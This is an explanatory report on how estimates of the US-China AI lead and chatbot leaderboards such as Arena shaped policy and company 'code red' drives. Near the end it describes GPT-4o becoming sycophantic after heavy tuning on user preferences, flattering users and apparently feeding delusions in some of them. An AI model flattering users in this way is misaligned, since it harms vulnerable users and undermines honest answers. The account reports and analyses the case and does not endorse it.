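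The controls on advanced chips could speed up China's work on chips while slowing its work on AI models, at least until Chinese factories could supply enough good chips of their own. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

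## Estimates of the American lead since DeepSeek

Six months after Liang complained about the chip ban, DeepSeek caused the biggest alarm yet about the American lead in AI. Its R1 reasoning model, released on 20 January 2025, did about as well as OpenAI's o1, and anyone could download it. Analysts have since made many different estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models. People in Washington have used these estimates to argue for tighter chip controls, looser chip sales, lighter regulation and talks with Beijing, so the estimates may not be deciding any of these policies.

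### What investors saw in R1

DeepSeek published its R1 model but no estimate of who was ahead. A month earlier, its technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1, had put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek noted in the same passage that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many journalists omitted that qualification and compared the figure with the billions that American companies were spending in total.

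On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17 percent, wiping out almost $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss on record. Together, the major American technology stocks temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars, according to Stanford HAI, which attributes the fall to fears that more efficient training would hurt existing businesses. Investors apparently worried less that China had caught up than that good models might need far fewer chips. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" that day, and the investor Marc Andreessen had already called it "AI's Sputnik moment".

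DeepSeek's cost claim was less impressive than it first appeared, because its figure for V3 covered only one stage of the work. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company's hardware had cost more than a billion dollars. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000, but that figure also covered only one stage. By then Nvidia's share price had more than recovered, and in July it had become the first company worth $4 trillion.

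Estimates of the American lead after DeepSeek released R1 depended on which release of OpenAI's o1 they counted from. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, put the lead at one month, which fits a count from the full version of o1 in December 2024. Arbel and Tokson put it at four months, counting from the preview in September 2024. Scores from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, are compatible with either estimate. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch's capabilities index, above o1-mini from September (136.6) and below the full o1 (142.7).

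American companies did not slow down when investors took fright. In the weeks after the crash, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta confirmed plans to spend more than $300 billion between them in 2025, largely on data centres. But Microsoft had announced its budget before R1 came out, and Meta had announced its own before the crash, so the alarm can't explain most of the total.

### How 3 percent can mean six months

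Epoch AI's index combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, on one scale. It uses a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams to find the test difficulties and model capabilities that best fit all the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. An analyst can estimate how many months behind a Chinese model is by looking up when an American model first reached the same score.

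Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model released in November 2025, scored 145.1 on the index. The first American model to score higher was OpenAI's o3, released almost seven months earlier, in April 2025. That gap is typical of the period since 2023, in which Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. The best model on the index has been American throughout that period.

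The same scores can also make the lead look much smaller. When Kimi K2 Thinking came out, the best American model scored 150.3, only 3.6 percent higher than Kimi. Neither this percentage nor the earlier figure is wrong, but the percentage is close to meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Epoch AI added 1,000 to every score, the gap would fall below half a percent without any model getting better or worse.

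Stanford HAI's estimate of the American lead comes from Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one had 1,464. Stanford HAI reports this as a lead of 2.7 percent and concludes that the gap "has effectively closed". On the chess-style scale that such ratings use, a 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model in about 56 percent of votes. The leading American score had risen by 98 points in the previous thirteen months, so 39 points was equivalent to about five months of progress. Stanford's 2.7 percent is therefore much closer to Epoch AI's estimate of seven months than it looks. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news site, reported only that the gap had "largely closed".

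Measuring a lead in months can also mislead, because when the frontier advances faster, the lead can shrink in months while the difference in ability stays the same or even grows. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rose by about 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, a rate at which an 8-point gap equals seven months. But Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and only four months. Together, those averages imply that the frontier has lately been gaining about 24 points a year.

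The US government runs its own tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier. The results that DeepSeek had chosen to publish implied two months. The choice of tests explains the difference:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
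| High-school maths competition (PUMaC) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing bugs in well-known software | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles, partly secret | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, secret | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

Tests that the best models have nearly mastered leave little room for a gap in scores. CAISI's method, like Epoch AI's, accounts for difficulty. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. CAISI rated GPT-5.5's capability at 1,260 and V4 Pro's at 800. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so on a task where V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

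CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, which is a good defence against the charge that it picked tests to make DeepSeek look bad. But outsiders can't check the secret tests, and CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American technology. DeepSeek has the opposite interest. The two estimates differ in the direction that suits their makers, as the US Air Force's and Army's estimates did during the missile gap.

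None of these estimates covers everything a government might mean by being ahead. They include only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's employees, for example, had a version of Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The estimates also leave out the number of chips available to run a model. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026, the writer Dan Wang says the United States has roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China.

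Capability also does not predict use. CAISI (2025) judged Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model to date, but it had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as R1 had. In early October 2026, a small DeepSeek model was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

Two months before R1, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security, had already proposed a major response to Chinese AI. The first recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Under the proposal, the government would sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give AI equipment the highest priority in defence supply.

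Such a programme makes sense only if China is pursuing the same goal, and the report offered little evidence that the Chinese government was. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese models were "several months or more" behind American ones. But he said Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI as a general-purpose technology across manufacturing, healthcare and government services, and did not aim at AGI.

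Congress didn't create the Manhattan Project-style programme that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had proposed. But in November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a plan to give scientists AI tools trained on federal data, with an order that compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The commission's focus had shifted by March 2026. Its *Two Loops* (2026) still describes a contest that will shape the balance of power for decades, but it concentrates on how cheap open models help China to put AI into factories, logistics and robots. If the contest depends on that kind of adoption, a six-month lead on a capability index matters less than the original proposal implied.

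### An order to keep score

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared a race but did not estimate the gap. It ordered CAISI to test Chinese models and publish the results, and gave it the wider job of assessing "the state of international AI competition". Assessments usually come before officials' belief in a race, but here officials who already believed in one created a regular supply of assessments.

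The first appeared that September, when CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found the largest gap in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, summed this up as "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and added that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. He was presumably addressing people choosing between American and Chinese products, and a large lead would give them more reason to choose American ones. A month after R1's release, officials in Washington had been citing DeepSeek as proof that the lead was in danger.

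CAISI's later work is harder to dismiss as advertising, because it includes results that an agency seeking only to please its minister would have had reason to keep quiet about. In 2025 CAISI reported that an American model could match DeepSeek's best at 35 percent lower cost, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published that July, the American lead was down to about six months overall and four months in hacking.

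The assessments have not obviously changed American policy, but they have given people in Washington a common reference point. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told Congress that China was generally thought to be about seven months behind, as AEI reports. He also asked for more money for CAISI, which would pay for more such estimates.

### Chips for a rival that is close behind

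Decisions about chip sales ought to show whether estimates of the American lead affect policy, because they are meant to control the size of that lead. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July the administration changed its mind and promised to grant the licences.

No published estimate of the gap between the two countries' models changed enough in those three months to explain the reversal. Lutnick justified it by saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on American technology. He also tied the decision to a trade deal under which China would supply rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers urgently needed.

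The next decision is better evidence that race assessments affect policy. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a 25 percent cut for the government. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the chips available to American buyers would stay about 18 months ahead of those available to Chinese buyers, and that officials had judged Huawei's systems comparable to what Nvidia would be selling. If the account is accurate, officials used two such assessments to set policy. But it came from an unnamed source while the administration was defending its choice, and both assessments concerned chips, not models.

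The H200 decision also revived the idea of keeping a lead of a fixed size, which Sullivan had abandoned in 2022. A government that sells its rival everything more than 18 months old has to keep measuring the gap, and if it measures the gap wrongly, its policy will be wrong too.

Both sides of the argument over selling advanced chips to China relied on the claim that China was close. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" and concluded that America should compete for the world's developers, including Chinese ones. The security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch opposed the sales. According to AEI, he told Congress that they were like selling the Soviets rockets during the space race. The Foundation for American Innovation similarly argued that OpenAI's models still led only because the company had far more computing power. Nvidia makes money from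 chip exports, so its estimate deserves some suspicion. But Huang and Alperovitch disagreed less about the size of the American lead than about whether Chinese customers would become dependent on Nvidia or use its chips to overtake American companies.

China's response does not fit either theory well. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 within weeks of the American reversal, and officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. The Chinese government had already decided that China should make its own chips, and it did not change course when the United States eased its restrictions.

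### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of an American lead of six to twelve months. Within a week, Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026), in the South China Morning Post, described a lead that had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

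Moonshot's own announcement said that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as Clark (2026) pointed out in *Import AI 465*. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot. K3 ranked third on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. The two models above it were 7 and 37 days old, so a reader could infer that K3 was weeks behind.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that K3 was about a month and a half behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind using Epoch AI's method and the first independent results. K3 was strong at agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up more than half of the Artificial Analysis index, but on the hardest mathematics it lost to a seven-month-old American model.

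Both figures measure how long ago American models were at China's current level. The blogger also estimated how long China would take to match the best existing American model. Projecting Moonshot's trend to the level of Mythos Preview gave 8.6 months from that model's release in April. This forward gap is longer because the Americans had recently pulled further ahead, and less certain because it assumes that the trend continues. But it is the relevant gap for an official estimating how soon China will have a particular capability, and newspapers almost never report it.

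Government tests found that K3 trailed the best American models in hacking, the area that worried the testers most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American testing bodies, appeared a week after the launch. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In tests on 41 software flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so on 20 flaws on average. But K3 did better than any earlier open-weight model, and it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The British institute had already found that open models' lag in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months.

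Other specialists gave similar estimates. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought K3 had cut the gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed six months, and at least four. He added that "the months are denser now", meaning that the frontier moves further each month than it used to. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that by September K3 had slipped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind new American models. The story nonetheless ran under a headline about China closing the gap.

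The alarm affected policy less than the headlines suggested it would. Chow found officials and analysts asking how tightly to control access to American models, whether to restrict Chinese ones at home and how to spread American technology abroad. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported new threats from the administration and accusations that Chinese companies had stolen intellectual property. But several of the restrictions under discussion were old. Interconnects, quoting Axios, notes that in 2025 the government had considered blacklisting Chinese AI laboratories and making American companies liable for breaches of Chinese models that they hosted. K3 gave supporters of these measures a new argument for what they already wanted, much as Japan had done for DARPA.

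K3 may also have slowed the race in one way. A free model that is nearly as good as the best limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, which leaves them less money for the next model and makes investors warier. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" for this reason, and Lambert agreed. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, suspected that this was why American companies lobbied against them (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). The race models in which a close rival makes the leader hurry do not account for a rival that releases its model for free.

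### What China says about its own position

Chinese companies generally admit to being behind, but by less than American testers estimate. DeepSeek estimated in April 2026 that its V4 models trailed the leaders by three to six months, according to crypto.news. That gap is larger than the two months its published test results implied, but smaller than CAISI's estimate of eight months. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two of Anthropic's latest models in coding, while CAISI found it well below an older Anthropic model on a secret test. These companies need customers and investors, so they have a reason to look strong.

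In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at "around 3 percent, the lowest on record". The figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of an American company, which had measured 9 percent in May and, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 6 percent in June. The China Daily article also quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who thought that DeepSeek had cut the gap from two to three years to two to three months. Bloomberg's analyst said the trend raised questions about how long America could stay ahead, which an American reader could take as a warning but China Daily presented as an achievement.

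The Chinese government's stated aims focus less on who is ahead. In the week of K3's release, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China would stay committed to open-source AI and to spreading it worldwide. Lambert notes that this was the first time a senior leader had endorsed the approach so directly, and infers that Beijing did not regard current models as very dangerous. By September the tone was more anxious. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political system, and he named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of models that could help attackers exploit security flaws.

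Chen's warning is one of the few public signs of how a Chinese official responsible for security sees American progress. It concerned what the models could do, and he didn't need an estimate of the lead to find them threatening. Chinese laboratories may not share the priorities that Chan attributes to policymakers. Lambert, who has visited several, thinks that most of them want to build the most intelligent model possible, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and that they first released their models openly because they needed users and attention.

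### Six months, for and against

By the end of 2026 anyone could find a number to suit an argument:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Estimate of China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| March | Stanford HAI | 2.7% |
| April | DeepSeek, in crypto.news | 3 to 6 months |
| May | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| July | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July | scaling01 on Kimi K3 | 1.5 months, or 4.4 to 5.3 |
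| October | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | About 3% |
| October | Zhang Yaqin, in China Daily | 2 to 3 months |
| November | Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency | 6 to 9 months |

In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November, Ahmed (2026) put China's lag at up to nine months and blamed export controls and an American crackdown on "distillation", or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Within two months, published assessments had described the gap both as the smallest ever and as widening.

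The estimates vary much less when percentages are converted into months and models are compared on a broad set of tests. Most careful estimates for 2026 then fall between four and nine months. People who accept that range still disagree about what to do. Mahmood cited seven months and wanted a task force against distillation and stricter security at American laboratories. Wang cited six to nine and thought that Americans had to overcome their fears of AI to pull ahead. The Washington Post reports that the administration defended sweeping away regulations as a way to win the race. It did so both when its own officials described China as far behind and when newspapers described it as level. OpenAI's Sam Altman had made a similar case to the Senate in May 2025, saying that America's lead was not large and that requiring government approval for new models would be "disastrous".

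Anthropic has used the American lead to argue for both restrictions on China and talks with it. In an essay on what 2028 might look like, the company wrote that America was in a very strong position but could lose it if Chinese companies kept finding ways around the limits on computing power. It also wrote that safety talks with China were most likely to succeed if democracies were clearly ahead. This is a version of the hopeful view in which the reassurance comes from a bigger lead rather than a better estimate. The argument doesn't explain why a government that was losing ground would trust the country holding it back. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips.

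Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 was a chance to test whether a modest American lead could make talks easier. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026), published in The New York Times on the day he arrived, reported that Western experts generally put the United States about six months ahead. It also reported that expectations of a serious agreement on AI were low, because both governments thought the race decisive and neither trusted the other. Stafford and Trager's model implies that a bargain between leader and laggard can depend on the gap being neither too small nor too large. Negotiators trying to judge whether the American lead met that condition would have found published estimates ranging from six weeks to most of a year.

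## Chatbot leaderboards and emergency drives at AI companies

Chatbot companies, their customers and the press all watch Arena, a public website that ranks models by users' votes, whereas officials can choose among many estimates of the American lead. Arena opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. In December 2025, ten days before OpenAI released a new model, Sam Altman told the company's staff in a memo that OpenAI should be at the top of Arena.

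### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a question and gets answers from two models. The site reveals their names only after the visitor has voted, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes on models whose names are visible don't affect the ranking. Arena then turns the votes into ratings on the scale that chess players use. If one model is d points ahead of another, its expected share of the votes between them is

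1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In December 2023, for example, GPT-4 Turbo had 1,217 points and the June version of GPT-4 had 1,153, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group that founded the site. Dividing the 64-point gap by 400 gives 0.16, 10^(−0.16) is about 0.69, and 1/1.69 is about 0.59. GPT-4 Turbo's expected share of votes against the June version was therefore about 59 percent. A lead of 200 points gives about 76 percent and a lead of 400 about 91 percent, according to RTS Arena, a site that rates game-playing AI models. These percentages depend only on the gap between two scores. Arena rescales the underlying numbers to look like chess ratings, a step that LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls "purely cosmetic".

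At first Arena adjusted the ratings after every vote, as chess federations do after games, so recent votes counted for more. Unlike chess players, most language models do not get better or worse after release, so in December 2023 the organisers switched to the Bradley-Terry method. It takes all the votes together and finds the ratings that make them most likely, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The method assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance, and Arena's best-known critics argue that they are not.

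### Choosing the best of 27

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that Arena let some companies test many unreleased versions of a model under code names and publish only the score of the version they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025.

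Every score is partly luck, because it depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. A company that enters ten versions and publishes the highest score will tend to pick one that was luckier than average, even if all ten are equally good. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Cohere, tried this with Cohere's models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them.

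The table shows how large these advantages would be if they reflected real differences in quality.

| Source of the advantage | Points | Share of votes it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 private tests, by Arena's estimate | 11 | 51.6% |
| Higher of two scores for identical copies | 17 | 52.4% |
| Higher of two scores for different versions | 38 | 55.4% |
| Best of 10 or 20 versions, in the critics' simulations | 50 to 100 | 57% to 64% |

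The simulations are the weakest evidence. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena replied that these figures came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. It also pointed out, correctly, that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margin of error, but a company that can choose the higher of two scores benefits from that error. The bias is largest in the days after a launch, when few new votes have arrived and journalists are reporting the rank.

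Arena denied having favourites. It wrote that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test unreleased models under it, including Cohere, which had tested nine since January 2025. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The software developer Simon Willison thought the reply missed the main point, which was that the public never learns how many attempts a high score took if companies can withdraw their worse scores.

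Private tests also give companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of everything users typed into Arena and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. To test how much such data helps, they trained a model on data that was 70 percent from Arena. Its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that imitates Arena, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it improved little at other tasks. Arena replied that the result doesn't show how human voters would react, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. The result still suggests that a company can get better at Arena's kind of question without building a more capable model. In the Kaggle contests, by contrast, a leaderboard also drew extra attempts, but a higher score meant more accurate predictions.

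The same paper contains one of the few recorded cases of rivals apparently responding to each other's rankings. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google took it back the next day. Nobody can develop a language model overnight, so Singh and colleagues infer that the companies were testing several versions in parallel. If the timing was deliberate, the ranking led the companies to announce existing models sooner.

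### Llama 4

Arena's best defence of private testing is that it helps companies find and release the model people like most. This defence holds only if the public gets the model that won the votes. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high ranking on Arena, but the version on the leaderboard was not the one people could download.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which Meta's entry gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis (The Decoder, 2025). Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Meta replied that it experimented with many versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid custom versions and that Meta had included "experimental" in the model's name. When Arena tested Meta's public version, it came 32nd, according to a social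 media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

The desire for a high rank clearly changed Meta's behaviour, but it affected what the company submitted to the leaderboard more than what it released to users. Some governments similarly improved their Doing Business score by changing rules on paper. Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs under a new leader later that year, but a disappointing model would be reason enough for that, whatever its rank.

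### Google's code red

At technology companies, a "code red" is an emergency drive in which managers move staff from other projects to one urgent task. Google declared one in December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that the chatbot could threaten the future of the company's search engine, according to Goldman (2025) in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*.

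Google was alarmed by a rival's product and by how fast people were adopting it. A published rank can't have caused the alarm, because no chatbot leaderboard existed yet. In 2023 Google merged its two AI divisions under Demis Hassabis, and its co-founder Sergey Brin, who had stepped back in 2019, returned to work on AI. By that December its first Gemini model matched ChatGPT on a series of benchmarks, according to *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025).

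Google also seems to have become less cautious. Pichai later said that before ChatGPT appeared, Google had held back its own chatbot because it "still had a lot of issues". In January 2023 The New York Times reported that the company had created a faster route through its internal fairness reviews and was willing to take more risk when releasing AI products. Google was embarrassed in 2024 when Gemini produced pictures of black Vikings and the company's search engine recommended glue as a pizza topping. The pictures were a side effect of an attempt to prevent offensive images, so haste may not explain them.

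### OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. It took first place on Arena with 1,501 points, which Google advertised in its launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. Gemini 3 Pro also ranked first of the 147 models then listed on Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page.

On 1 December Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a code red. Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents* reports that he wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and more personal, and to answer a wider range of questions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) adds that he called for a "surge". He encouraged temporary transfers between teams, and staff responsible for improving ChatGPT were to hold daily calls. To make room for this work, OpenAI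 would delay its plans to sell advertising, its shopping and health agents, and Pulse, a personal assistant, the Associated Press (2025) reported.

*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces at length the most detailed account of OpenAI's emergency drive, a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted side projects such as the video generator Sora to pause for eight weeks. His first priority was better model performance, to come from "better use of user signals", meaning data on which answers users prefer. As an example, he said "we should be at the top of things like LM arena".

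That sentence is unusually good evidence that a decision maker took a ranking seriously, because Altman was instructing his own employees, whereas politicians often cite rankings to persuade the public.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told reporters that the model was not a direct response to Gemini 3 and that OpenAI had been building it "for many months" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, Fortune). Selected customers had been testing it for several weeks, so a working version existed before the code red. Simo said the emergency had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing.

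This is convincing about how the model came to exist, but less convincing about its release date. The Journal's sources said that executives had overruled employees who wanted to delay the release to improve the model. The executives hoped the model would give OpenAI new momentum. Competition may therefore have brought the release of GPT-5.2 forward by some weeks, although OpenAI denies it and nobody has published the original schedule.

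The code red also changed what people worked on as much as how fast they worked. According to Fortune (2025), Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told a conference that much of the purpose was to improve the models faster in chosen areas. The Journal's reporters thought Altman was siding with colleagues who wanted a more popular chatbot over researchers who wanted to pursue AGI. If they were right, the drive may have slowed the research that matters most in models of an AI race. An OpenAI spokeswoman denied that the two aims conflicted.

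### Rank, users and money

OpenAI had several reasons for alarm. ChatGPT still had more than 800 million weekly users, but visits to its website fell from about 6 billion in October to 5.84 billion in November, while visits to Gemini rose by 14 percent to 1.35 billion. Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI had 27 percent of the business market and Anthropic 40 percent. OpenAI disputed those figures, and Kahn and colleagues point out that Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

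OpenAI also needed money. It had signed deals for up to $1.4 trillion of data centres and chips and was counting on raising another $100 billion, so it could not risk looking like a company in decline. The launch of Gemini 3 sent Google's shares up sharply, PPC Land reported. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini AI outpaces ChatGPT* also mentions that GPT-5 was poorly received that summer, with some users complaining that it felt clinical.

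Earlier episodes suggest that competition for users mattered more than leaderboard rank in prompting these emergencies. Google declared its emergency when no chatbot leaderboard existed. In November 2024, OpenAI lost first place on Arena after holding it for a single day, and no emergency is publicly known to have followed. In October 2025, a month before Gemini 3 came out, OpenAI's executives declared a "code orange" and pushed staff to speed up ChatGPT's growth. By then, Google's app had briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store, a ranking that reflects downloads.

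Pressure from investors is harder to separate from the loss of users, because a company that loses users also becomes harder to finance. But a company trying mainly to reassure investors with quick revenue would be unlikely to have postponed its advertising business. Altman apparently put the quality of ChatGPT first and expected money to follow.

Leaderboards also help developers who buy access to models notice when a rival has become better. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that if Google overtook OpenAI in raw performance, it would "basically" kill the business of selling this access. Still, if Arena had closed in October 2025, OpenAI would have faced the same Google model and fall in traffic, and would probably have declared an emergency anyway. The ranking had more influence on how OpenAI responded, because it gave Altman a target and steered his staff towards the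 kind of data that wins votes.

The first emergency led to the second three years later. ChatGPT alarmed Google, Google's reorganised laboratories produced Gemini 3, and Gemini 3 alarmed OpenAI. The rival's response is easier to see here than in most of the contests between governments, but each company was reacting mostly to a better product rather than to a published assessment of who was ahead.

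### Whether safety work suffered

There is little public evidence that the code red of 2025 weakened OpenAI's safety work. The employees who asked for a delay wanted to improve GPT-5.2, and the Journal does not mention safety tests as their reason. Press accounts do not compare the time OpenAI spent testing GPT-5.2 with the time it spent testing earlier models. A system card, the document in which a company describes a model's safety tests, can't show whether safety work was weakened unless it also states how long the tests took and which ones the company left out.

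Simo said that GPT-5.2 improved on "pretty much every dimension of safety", including its answers to users at risk of self-harm, though the tests were OpenAI's own. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than a month after GPT-5.1, but the two models' development may have overlapped for much longer, so the short gap does not necessarily mean that GPT-5.2 was rushed.

The instruction to use more data from users is a better reason for concern, because OpenAI had relied heavily on such data before. According to the people who spoke to the Journal, early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on users' preferences showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. OpenAI then put an anonymous version on Arena, where it did far better than expected. After its launch in May 2024, GPT-4o topped the leaderboard with record scores. Its success encouraged engineers to keep using the same kind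 of data for later updates, although some employees had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

By the spring of 2025 GPT-4o had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. Some people who talked to it at length became delusional or manic. Families of users who had become delusional or died by suicide began to sue. OpenAI says it is still unclear how far chatbots cause such illness.

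The GPT-4o case is the strongest evidence that a capability leaderboard contributed to a safety problem. Arena was only part of the cause, since OpenAI's internal figures also showed that GPT-4o kept people coming back, which a company would have noticed without any leaderboard. The damage came from engineers tuning the model to a measure that rewarded flattery, and had little to do with cutting tests to save time.

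OpenAI responded by declaring a "code orange" on sycophancy and moving more resources to the problem. In October 2025, the month of its drive for growth, it reported a 65 percent fall in ChatGPT answers that did not fully comply with its rules on mental health. An emergency drive can evidently serve safety as well as speed. By December Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user data and could use more of that data.

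### A scoreboard that sells to the players

In 2026, Arena's ranking affected Arena's own valuation more clearly than any other company's. Arena raised $150 million in January at a valuation of $1.7 billion, nine months after its founders turned the university project into a company. The Next Web (2026) calls Arena the de facto scorecard for the most advanced models.

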